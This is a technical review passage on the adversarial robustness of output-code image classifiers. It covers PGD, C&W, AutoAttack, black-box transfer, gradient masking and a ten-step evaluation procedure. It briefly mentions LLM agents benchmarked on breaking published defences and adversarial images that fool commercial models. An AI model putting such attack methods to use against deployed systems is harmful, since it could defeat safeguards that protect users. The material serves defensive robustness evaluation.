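PGD took 200 steps, each a third of the budget (about 0.01 on CIFAR-10). With steps this large, the attack can't converge. An image may be misclassified at step 150 and classified correctly again at step 200, so the result depends on whether the attack saves successful images along the way or returns only the last one.

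The C&W attack used five rounds of binary search with 1,000 steps each. Philippon and Gagné counted an attack as successful only if the change had an L2 length of at most 1.0. For comparison, changing every pixel value by the full L∞ budget of 0.031 gives an L2 length of 1.72.

The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that four of the models classified correctly under each L∞ attack.

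| Attack | 16 bits, separate networks | 16 bits, four per extractor | 64 bits, separate networks | 16 ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.9 | 41.2 | 69.5 | 45.3 |
| PGD | 41.1 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 0.4 |
| PGD, es | 26.4 | 1.4 | 34.0 | 0.4 |
| PGD, es and + | 27.7 | 12.1 | 38.6 | 61.3 |
| PGD, cw | 41.8 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| PGD, cw and + | 43.7 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 0.1 |
| PGD, cw and es | 26.6 | 2.0 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
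| PGD, cw, es and + | 27.5 | 1.4 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

Removing a squashing function can weaken an attack instead of fixing it, as happened with the ordinary ensemble, which kept 61.3% accuracy. Without the softmax in each network, the ensemble adds up raw logits, so the true class's lead accumulates across all 16 networks and probably saturates the softmax inside the cross-entropy loss. With the margin loss, which contains no softmax, the same change to the model reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

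### Separate networks did better under nearly every attack

The table below gives each CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under whichever L∞ attack and whichever L2 attack lowered it most.

| Model | Extractors | No attack | Strongest L∞ attack | Strongest L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Six ordinary networks | 6 | 89.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 ordinary networks | 16 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
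| 16 bits, four per extractor | 4 | 88.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 16 bits, two per extractor | 8 | 87.5 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 16 | 85.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| 32 bits, four per extractor | 8 | 89.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 32 bits, two per extractor | 16 | 88.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| 32 bits, separate networks | 32 | 86.6 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 64 bits, four per extractor | 16 | 90.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 64 bits, two per extractor | 32 | 89.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
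| 64 bits, separate networks | 64 | 87.5 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

At every code length, accuracy under attack rises as fewer bits share an extractor. The only exception is under PGD with cross-entropy and no tanh, a version that was also weak against the ordinary ensembles. Accuracy on unaltered images falls by about 2.7 points from four bits per extractor to one.

Model size could also explain the gain, because models with fewer bits per extractor are larger. Comparing the four models that have 16 extractors and between 8.1 and 8.6 million weights largely removes this difference. Under the strongest L∞ attack, accuracy is 0.0% for the ordinary ensemble, 5.6% for the 64-bit code with four bits per extractor, 11.7% for the 32-bit code with two bits per extractor and 26.4% for the 16-bit code with separate networks. The longer codes are far less robust than the 16-bit code despite their greater Hamming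 distance, which supports the hypothesis that shared layers are the problem.

It is less clear how much the code itself contributes. Philippon and Gagné trained the coded models with the hinge loss for 1,000 passes through the data, at learning rates they chose for those models, but trained the ordinary networks with cross-entropy for 400 passes. Ten separate networks, each trained with the hinge loss to recognise one class, would have been a useful control. Gupta and Amin tested a similar one-per-class model, trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell to 0.0% at nearly the same budget, so separate networks alone are probably not enough for robustness.

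### Longer codes only looked better

When each bit has its own network, changing the loss function reverses the ranking of the code lengths. The numbers below are accuracies under PGD when the attack keeps any successful adversarial example it finds.

| Loss used by the attack | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.4 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Margin | 26.6 | 25.0 | 23.6 |

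Longer codes appear more robust when the attack uses cross-entropy, but slightly less robust when it uses the margin loss. The likely reason is the softmax saturation suspected above in Gupta and Amin's dense codes, which gets worse as the distance between codewords grows. If every bit is correct with a logit of size 1, the true class leads by about 12 at a distance of 8 and by about 49 at a distance of 32. In the second case, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1, which removes part of the gradient.

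Longer codes had also looked more robust in Verma and Swami's PGD tests on CIFAR-10. That trend may have had a different cause, since their decoder had other faults, but the new results show that a weak attack alone can produce such a trend.

The fall from 26.4% to 23.6% under the strongest L∞ attacks is small. With 2,000 images, each figure has a 95% margin of error of about two points, and retraining the same model might change it further. The fall from 27.0% to 16.3% under L2 attacks is much too large to be sampling error.

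Philippon and Gagné attribute the better result for 16 bits to "row separation", but they presumably mean column separation, because they point to their limits on the distance between columns. Those limits are looser for longer codes, so two bit classifiers in the 64-bit code can have the same training target for 90% of the images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary code length and column separation independently.

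### Smaller gains on Fashion-MNIST

On Fashion-MNIST, Philippon and Gagné used larger budgets: 0.06 for L∞ attacks and 1.5 for L2. They tested codes of 16 and 32 bits.

| Model | No attack | Strongest L∞ attack | Strongest L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 85.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Six ordinary networks | 87.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 ordinary networks | 87.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 bits, four per extractor | 83.9 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
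| 16 bits, two per extractor | 84.0 | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.2 | 29.0 | 15.8 |
| 32 bits, four per extractor | 83.4 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| 32 bits, two per extractor | 83.4 | 26.8 | 10.9 |
| 32 bits, separate networks | 85.0 | 28.5 | 13.8 |

On Fashion-MNIST, separate networks again do best, but their lead over an ordinary ensemble of equal size is smaller. For the 16-bit code under L∞ attacks, the lead is 18.5 points, compared with 26.4 on CIFAR-10. Philippon and Gagné suggest that bit classifiers learn more varied features from complex images, and leave the question to future work. The ordinary ensembles also became more accurate under attack as they grew, unlike on CIFAR-10, so part of the benefit comes from using many networks.

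### How many bits an attack flips

If separate networks help because their errors don't coincide, an attack should flip fewer of their bits at once. To check this, Philippon and Gagné measured the Hamming distance between the output for each attacked CIFAR-10 image and the correct codeword. An attacker needs at least 4 wrong bits to fool a 16-bit code, 8 for a 32-bit code and 16 for a 64-bit code.

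When four bits share an extractor, the most common number of wrong bits equals the minimum distance between codewords, which is 8, 16 or 32 depending on the code. The simplest explanation is that these attacks flip every bit that separates two classes, although flipping half of them would be enough for at least a tie. With separate networks, the number of wrong bits is more spread out and closer to that half. For the 16-bit code, there is a small peak near four wrong bits and none at eight.

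One would expect this if shared layers align the gradients of different bits, so that one change to the image can flip many of them with little extra distortion. But a weak attack also flips fewer bits, so the measurement can't distinguish varied bit classifiers from a weak attack. Comparing the directions of the bits' gradients would have been a more direct test, but Philippon and Gagné did not report that comparison.

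### Is the 26.4% genuine?

The retest found evidence against the form of gradient masking that protected the 2019 models. Removing tanh did not strengthen the L∞ attacks. With the margin loss, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 27.5%. Removing tanh did strengthen the L2 attack, under which accuracy fell from 30.5% to 27.0%, so tanh had slightly hindered that attack.

The attack also works on closely related models. It reduced the accuracy of the 16-bit code with four bits per extractor to 1.4%, and that model has the same decoder, loss function and code length. If the decoder were blocking the gradient, it should have protected this model too.

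Philippon and Gagné conclude from a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget that masking does not occur or has a very limited effect. Under PGD with the margin loss and saved successes, every coded model in their CIFAR-10 tests had an accuracy of about 0% at a budget of 0.08. This curve is much more convincing than the one from 2019. A change of 0.08 is only about 20 brightness levels, so the attack finds adversarial examples close to most images. It may still miss some adversarial examples within the smaller budget of 0.031.

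Saving successes lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 26.4%, so plain PGD had already fooled the model on more than a third of its apparent failures and then moved on to an image that the model classified correctly. An attack that moves past successes like this may also pass close to other adversarial examples without reaching them. Smaller steps, or steps that shrink during the attack, would be an obvious next test.

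Several other parts of a thorough search are missing. Philippon and Gagné describe no random restarts, and all their attacks are untargeted, so none tries each wrong class in turn. They also report no gradient-free attacks or examples transferred from another model. Tramèr and colleagues had used restarts and separate targets to bring the 2019 defence's accuracy below 5%.

A multi-targeted attack could matter even more for separate networks, because an attack that switches between wrong classes wastes more of its budget if each network responds to different changes in the image. At the 2020 settings, a multi-targeted attack would take up to 22.5 times as many steps per image as one of the 200-step runs, which is feasible for networks this small.

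The 26.4% is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The 2019 checklist instead recommends a per-image figure, which counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. If Philippon and Gagné used the same 2,000 images throughout, they could have calculated this figure from the L∞ attacks they had already run, with almost no extra computation. If, for example, 80% of the images that survived the best attack also survived all the others, accuracy would be about 21%.

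Separate networks probably make a code harder to attack than shared ones, since the advantage appears on both datasets and in both norms. The 26.4% remains an upper bound, and the published tests give no reliable way to estimate how much lower the true figure is.

### Training each bit on its own attacks

Philippon and Gagné also combined their 16-bit code with adversarial training. Song and colleagues had trained all bit classifiers on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble. Philippon and Gagné object that such an attack needs to flip only four bits of a 16-bit code, so the other classifiers train on perturbations that have little to do with their own weaknesses.

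Their alternative is to attack each bit classifier separately during training. For every batch of images, PGD searches for changes that increase one bit's hinge loss, and that bit's network then trains on the altered images. With 16 bits, each batch has 16 differently altered copies. The aim is to increase the smallest change that flips each bit. The decoder can then correct the few bits that still fail.

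The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Both attacks keep their successes.

| Training | PGD steps in training | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 85.8 | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| Attacks on each bit | 2 | 80.7 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Attacks on each bit | 5 | 75.2 | 44.2 | 44.6 |
| Attacks on the whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 |
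| Attacks on the whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| Attacks on the whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5 | 34.8 | 36.1 |

With two steps, the two methods have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, but per-bit training is 7.4 points more accurate under PGD with cross-entropy. They should also need similar amounts of computation, because one gradient step on the whole ensemble goes through all 16 networks, and one step for each bit goes through the same 16 networks separately.

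Using more steps in training helps little. For per-bit training, going from two steps to five raises accuracy under attack by 2.6 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points. For whole-ensemble training, ten steps do no better than five, and the small difference could be due to chance.

The hinge loss may weaken per-bit training. Its gradient is zero wherever the logit is beyond 1 on the correct side, so PGD doesn't move there. If Philippon and Gagné used exactly this form of the loss in the attack, the images that a bit classifier handles most confidently would stay almost unchanged in training. Leaving out the maximum with 0 would give the attack a gradient everywhere.

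They tested these models less thoroughly than the others. The published results include no L2 attack, no attack with tanh removed and no plot of accuracy against budget. These omissions matter because training on short attacks can produce misleading gradients, as it did for the adversarially trained Inception v3. Two steps, each a third of the budget, can't reach the edge of the allowed region if they start at the original image.

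### No test against an adversarially trained single network

The preprint includes no adversarially trained network without a code, which would have been the most informative comparison. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network in Verma and Swami's tests was more accurate than any adversarially trained model in the table above, both on unaltered images (87.1%) and under PGD (47.0%). But that network has more than five times as many weights as the 16-bit code, and Verma and Swami used a different version of PGD.

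A fair test would give a single network about eight million weights, train it adversarially with the same amount of computation as the code, and run the same attacks on both. An ensemble of 16 small, adversarially trained ordinary networks would be another useful baseline. Philippon and Gagné give no training times, so readers can't compare how much computation the methods need. Their experiments show that per-bit training suits this code better than whole-ensemble training, but they don't show that adding a code improves on adversarial training alone.

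Philippon and Gagné released their source code, but nobody appears to have published a replication of their model or an attack on it. Chou and Chen cite the preprint in their 2025 paper but did not test its model.

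## How to tell a strong attack from a weak one, 2020 to 2026

Several of the doubtful results above came from badly chosen attack settings, such as too few steps or a loss that saturates. Since 2020, researchers have built attack suites that need no tuning and methods for testing whether an attack works.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

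- Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy chooses its own step size and runs for 100 steps.
- APGD with a new targeted loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn, again for 100 steps each.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It searches at random, guided by the model's class scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

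APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which let it explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. At a budget of 0.031, the steps can shrink from 0.062 to less than 0.001. Philippon and Gagné used steps of about 0.01 throughout.

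The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

DLR = −( z_y − max[zᵢ : i ≠ y] ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the softmax probability of the strongest rival falls from about 2% to e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. A defence therefore can't block this loss just by inflating its outputs.

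Croce and Hein show how much the scale of the logits can affect an attack. They tested a CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the model's accuracy at 79.7%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, as the 2019 checklist recommended. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

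Their main results include the Max-Mahalanobis centre defence, a close relative of output codes, but no output code itself. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for this defence and two others, at budgets of 0.031 or 8/255, which are almost the same. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
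|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres, second model | 55.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| K-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The first Max-Mahalanobis model has a true robust accuracy of zero, although it appears by far the most robust in the table when the attack uses cross-entropy. The second model is less accurate on unaltered images (80.9% against 93.5%), which suggests that it combines the defence with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy of 43.5% is no better than that of adversarial training alone.

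Targeting each wrong class also made the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts.

### What AutoAttack needs from a coded classifier

AutoAttack is designed for models that output one score per class and predict the class with the largest score. If someone ran it on a coded classifier's 16 logits, one per code bit, it would treat the position of the largest logit as the predicted class. Most images would look misclassified before the attack started, and the measured accuracy would be meaningless.

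The tester should give AutoAttack the class scores computed after the codebook is applied. For a code of +1s and −1s, these can be the correlations z·Cₖ between the raw logits z and each codeword Cₖ. As with the repaired attack of 2020, the scores should bypass tanh, the maximum with 0 and the logarithm, and the tester has to check every returned image on the original classifier. The scores should also bypass softmax, because AutoAttack applies its own where it needs one. Running AutoAttack on the original decoder as well may find different adversarial examples.

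Square Attack benefits from the raw scores too. It needs no gradient, but it does need scores that change with the image. If tanh is saturated at every bit, small changes to the image leave all the scores the same, and the random search has nothing to guide it. *Beware the Black-Box* makes the general point that masking can defeat score-based attacks.

A Hadamard code can also initially keep the DLR loss from changing when an attack lowers the true class's score. Suppose all 16 bits are correct with logits of size 1. The true class has a score of 16 and every other class 0, so the DLR loss is −16/16 = −1. If the attack shrinks every logit to a quarter of its size, the true class's score falls to 4, but the loss is −4/4, which is still −1. The targeted version behaves in the same way. The attack can still make progress by raising the target's score. The margin loss rises from −16 to −4 in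 this example, so a test of a Hadamard code should include both losses.

### Why no fixed suite is enough

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively, because for any attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. A defence that does well against old attacks, including adaptive attacks designed for other defences, has therefore only passed a sanity check.

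Four of their thirteen defences were also tested with AutoAttack. In two cases, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. With k-winners-take-all, for example, a tiny change to the image changes which activations are the largest, so the model's output jumps and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, found no adversarial examples, and the full suite left 18.5% accuracy.

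Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient at each step from 20,000 small random changes to the image. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced a similar model's accuracy to 0.16%. The attack is simple, but choosing it required understanding why the ordinary gradient was useless.

AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, such as the Reed-Muller classifier with rejection or the Hadamard detector described above. The tester first has to add the rejection rule to the attack's goal.

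Later tools also automated the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which builds a combination of attacks from components like those in AutoAttack. It also describes CAA, a 2021 method that searches for a good sequence of attacks. Both can find better combinations, but neither is designed to inspect a defence's code for problems such as an unstable logarithm. Agents based on large language models could in principle do that, and the AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether they can break published defences on their own.

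### Attackers who cannot see inside

*Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences, including Verma and Swami's 32-bit ensemble, against attackers who did not know the weights or architecture. The attackers made their adversarial examples on a substitute network.

In the weaker version, the attacker had all the training images with their original labels but could not query the defence. In the adaptive version, the attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training images and asked the defence to label them, receiving only the predicted class for each. The attacker then doubled the set by adding slightly altered copies of the images and repeated the process, for four rounds of training in total. An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs up to 400,000 labels, while one who starts with 1% needs about 4,000.

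The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each model classified correctly. The examples were generated with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which is related to PGD but carries part of each step's direction into the next. MIM was the most effective of the six attack methods against the undefended networks. The study reports each defence's accuracy as a difference from that of the undefended network, so the figures for the code are the sum of that difference and the undefended network's accuracy.

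| Attacker's training images | CIFAR-10, code | CIFAR-10, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, code | Fashion-MNIST, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without queries | 38.1 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 35.1 |
| 1%, with queries | 93.3 | 79.3 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| 25%, with queries | 41.4 | 59.7 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| 50%, with queries | 28.1 | 42.6 | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| 75%, with queries | 22.9 | 39.2 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| 100%, with queries | 22.9 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 11.1 |

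On CIFAR-10, the code helped only against the attacker with 1% of the data. Against attackers with 25% to 75%, the coded model was 14 to 18 points easier to fool than the undefended one. This may be due to the architecture rather than the code. The undefended model was a 56-layer network, whereas the coded model used Verma and Swami's smaller networks, which are closer in design to the attacker's substitute model. Adversarial examples may transfer more easily between similar networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the code helped by 4 to 9 points.

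One of the warning signs of gradient masking identified in 2018 is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Verma and Swami measured 57.4% accuracy for the 32-bit model under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, but the black-box attack left only 22.9%. The tables in *Beware the Black-Box* give no perturbation budget, so the two figures may not refer to changes of the same size. Still, the direction of the gap fits the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that a repaired white-box attack reduced accuracy to under 5%.

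Researchers still use this comparison to argue that their defences do not mask gradients. *Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification*, published in 2023, used a lenient version of the test, attacking its models with examples made on an undefended substitute. A model that masks gradients could pass this version simply because the substitute doesn't resemble it. On CIFAR-10, the coded model was 15 points more accurate against a substitute trained on the original labels than against one trained on the coded model's predictions. For an output code, a better substitute would use the same codebook and the same number of separate networks.

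The choice of attack on the substitute also affects the result. When the attacker had all the data, the coded CIFAR-10 model still classified 98.8% of the C&W examples correctly. C&W stops just across the substitute's class boundary, so its examples often don't cross another model's boundary. A tester who used only C&W would conclude that the code was almost immune to transfer attacks.

### Watching the attack fail

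These methods all measure the defence, but one can also examine the attack while it runs. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) classify failures of gradient-based attacks by what goes wrong in the optimisation. They propose six indicators that detect these failures automatically, and a fix for each kind. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas.

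For an output code, it would help to record at least the following:

- The share of images whose gradient is exactly zero at the start. A high share points to saturation in tanh or softmax.
- The loss at each step. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps, and if it jumps up and down, the steps are probably too large.
- Whether the attack fooled the model at any step but returned a different image, as plain PGD often did with Philippon and Gagné's 16-bit code.
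- How many images fool the version without tanh but not the original classifier. If there are many, the attack is probably pushing a few logits very far when it should be changing more bits.
- How many bits have the wrong sign at the end. If most failed attacks stop one bit short of the number needed, more restarts or a different target class may be enough.

Such measurements can explain a failure and suggest a fix, but they can detect only the problems someone has thought to measure. For example, a loss can rise smoothly to a local maximum, with normal gradients throughout, while an adversarial example lies elsewhere in the allowed region.

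### Planting an adversarial example

In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing an attack in a situation where adversarial examples are known to exist. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the real model is not evidence of robustness. The test can be used without knowing why an attack failed.

One could apply the idea to a coded classifier by changing only the last layer of each bit classifier. Take an image x of class y, a wrong class t, and a random point x* within the budget around x. Let φ(v) be the features that enter the last layer of a bit classifier for an input v. For every bit j in which the codewords of y and t differ, replace the logit by

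zⱼ(v) = 2a · C_yⱼ · u·(φ(v) − m) / ‖u‖²

where u = φ(x) − φ(x*), m is the midpoint between φ(x) and φ(x*), and a is the typical size of the original model's logits. At x this logit is a·C_yⱼ, and at x* it is −a·C_yⱼ, which equals a·C_tⱼ. Set the remaining bits to the value that both codewords share, multiplied by a. The decoder then returns class y for x and class t for x*, so an adversarial example certainly exists. The only requirement is that the features at the two points differ.

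The test leaves the decoder and the feature extractors unchanged, so it still contains the parts most likely to block the attack. Suppose a is 10. Tanh is then saturated at every bit, so PGD with the gradient of the original decoder can't move from x and misses the planted example. An attack on the raw correlations has a usable gradient and might find the example. If a were 1, both attacks would have usable gradients and the test would miss the problem, so the new logits must be as large as the original ones.

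The tester repeats this for perhaps a few hundred images and reports how often the attack succeeds. Random search should serve as a control. If random points within the budget fool the modified classifier almost as often as the attack does, the planted examples are too easy to find, and success on the test is weak evidence that the attack is strong.

Failing this test is strong evidence that an attack is weak, but passing it is weaker evidence that the attack is strong. The new last layer separates just two points, and its loss may be easier to maximise than that of the real classifier, which has ten classes and 16 trained bits. An attack that misses 30% of the planted examples in the modified model does not necessarily miss 30% of the real ones, so its success rate on that model can't be used as a correction factor.

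### Which defences have held up?

In 2020, Croce and Hein described adversarial training as one of the few defenses that nobody had broken. Nearly all of the most robust models in their study used variations of it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the original adversarially trained network's accuracy to 44.0%, only three points below the reported figure. The best model, which was also trained on extra data, had 59.5% accuracy under the same attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since taken over such comparisons and covered more than 120 models by 2022. It lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

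Philippon and Gagné measured 44.2% for their code after adversarial training on each bit, but they used only two versions of untargeted PGD and not AutoAttack, so their result is not comparable with these figures.

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a given budget can push their accuracy below a certain level. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study had 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and a verified lower bound of 93.3%. A stronger attack at that budget could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.7 points. None of the output codes discussed above has a comparable lower bound for changes to the image.

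Image models in general remain vulnerable. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fooled commercial models such as GPT-5.4 with adversarial examples made by running ordinary PGD on public image models (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*).

### A test procedure for output codes

The procedure below combines these methods. The order matters because the early steps take little compute and can reveal faults that would make the later results meaningless. None of the code defences described above has published results for every step.

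| Step | What to do | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. Train a one-hot ensemble of the same size and an adversarially trained network as baselines. | A gain that comes from extra networks or different training |
| 2 | Run the attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy must fall to the share of a single class, because a uniform grey image is within reach. | An attack that misses an adversarial example anyone can construct |
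| 3 | Measure the bit logits and count the images with a zero gradient. | Saturation in tanh, softmax or the logarithm |
| 4 | Attack the raw correlations with the margin loss, and check each result on the original decoder. | Masking by the decoder |
| 5 | Aim at each wrong class in turn, with several random starts and shrinking steps. Keep every success, and double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. | A search that is too short or keeps switching between classes |
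| 6 | Plant adversarial examples and run the attack from step 5 on them. If it misses many, return to step 3. | A weak attack, whatever the cause |
| 7 | Run AutoAttack on the class scores, with and without tanh. | Mistakes in the custom attack, or a dependence on one loss |
| 8 | Run an attack that uses only the predicted class, and transfer examples from a substitute with the same codebook. | Masking that remains in the feature extractors |
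| 9 | If the defence rejects inputs, require each adversarial example to pass the rejection rule as well. | A detector that works only against attackers who ignore it |
| 10 | Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and run the same attacks on the baselines. | An accuracy that is too high because different attacks fail on different images |

Steps 4 and 5 correspond to the attack that broke the 2019 defence. If accuracy falls sharply at step 7 or 8, the custom attack has missed something, and the tester should find out what before reporting a figure. The accuracy that remains after all ten steps is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the best way to check it is to release the code and trained model so that others can try to break them.
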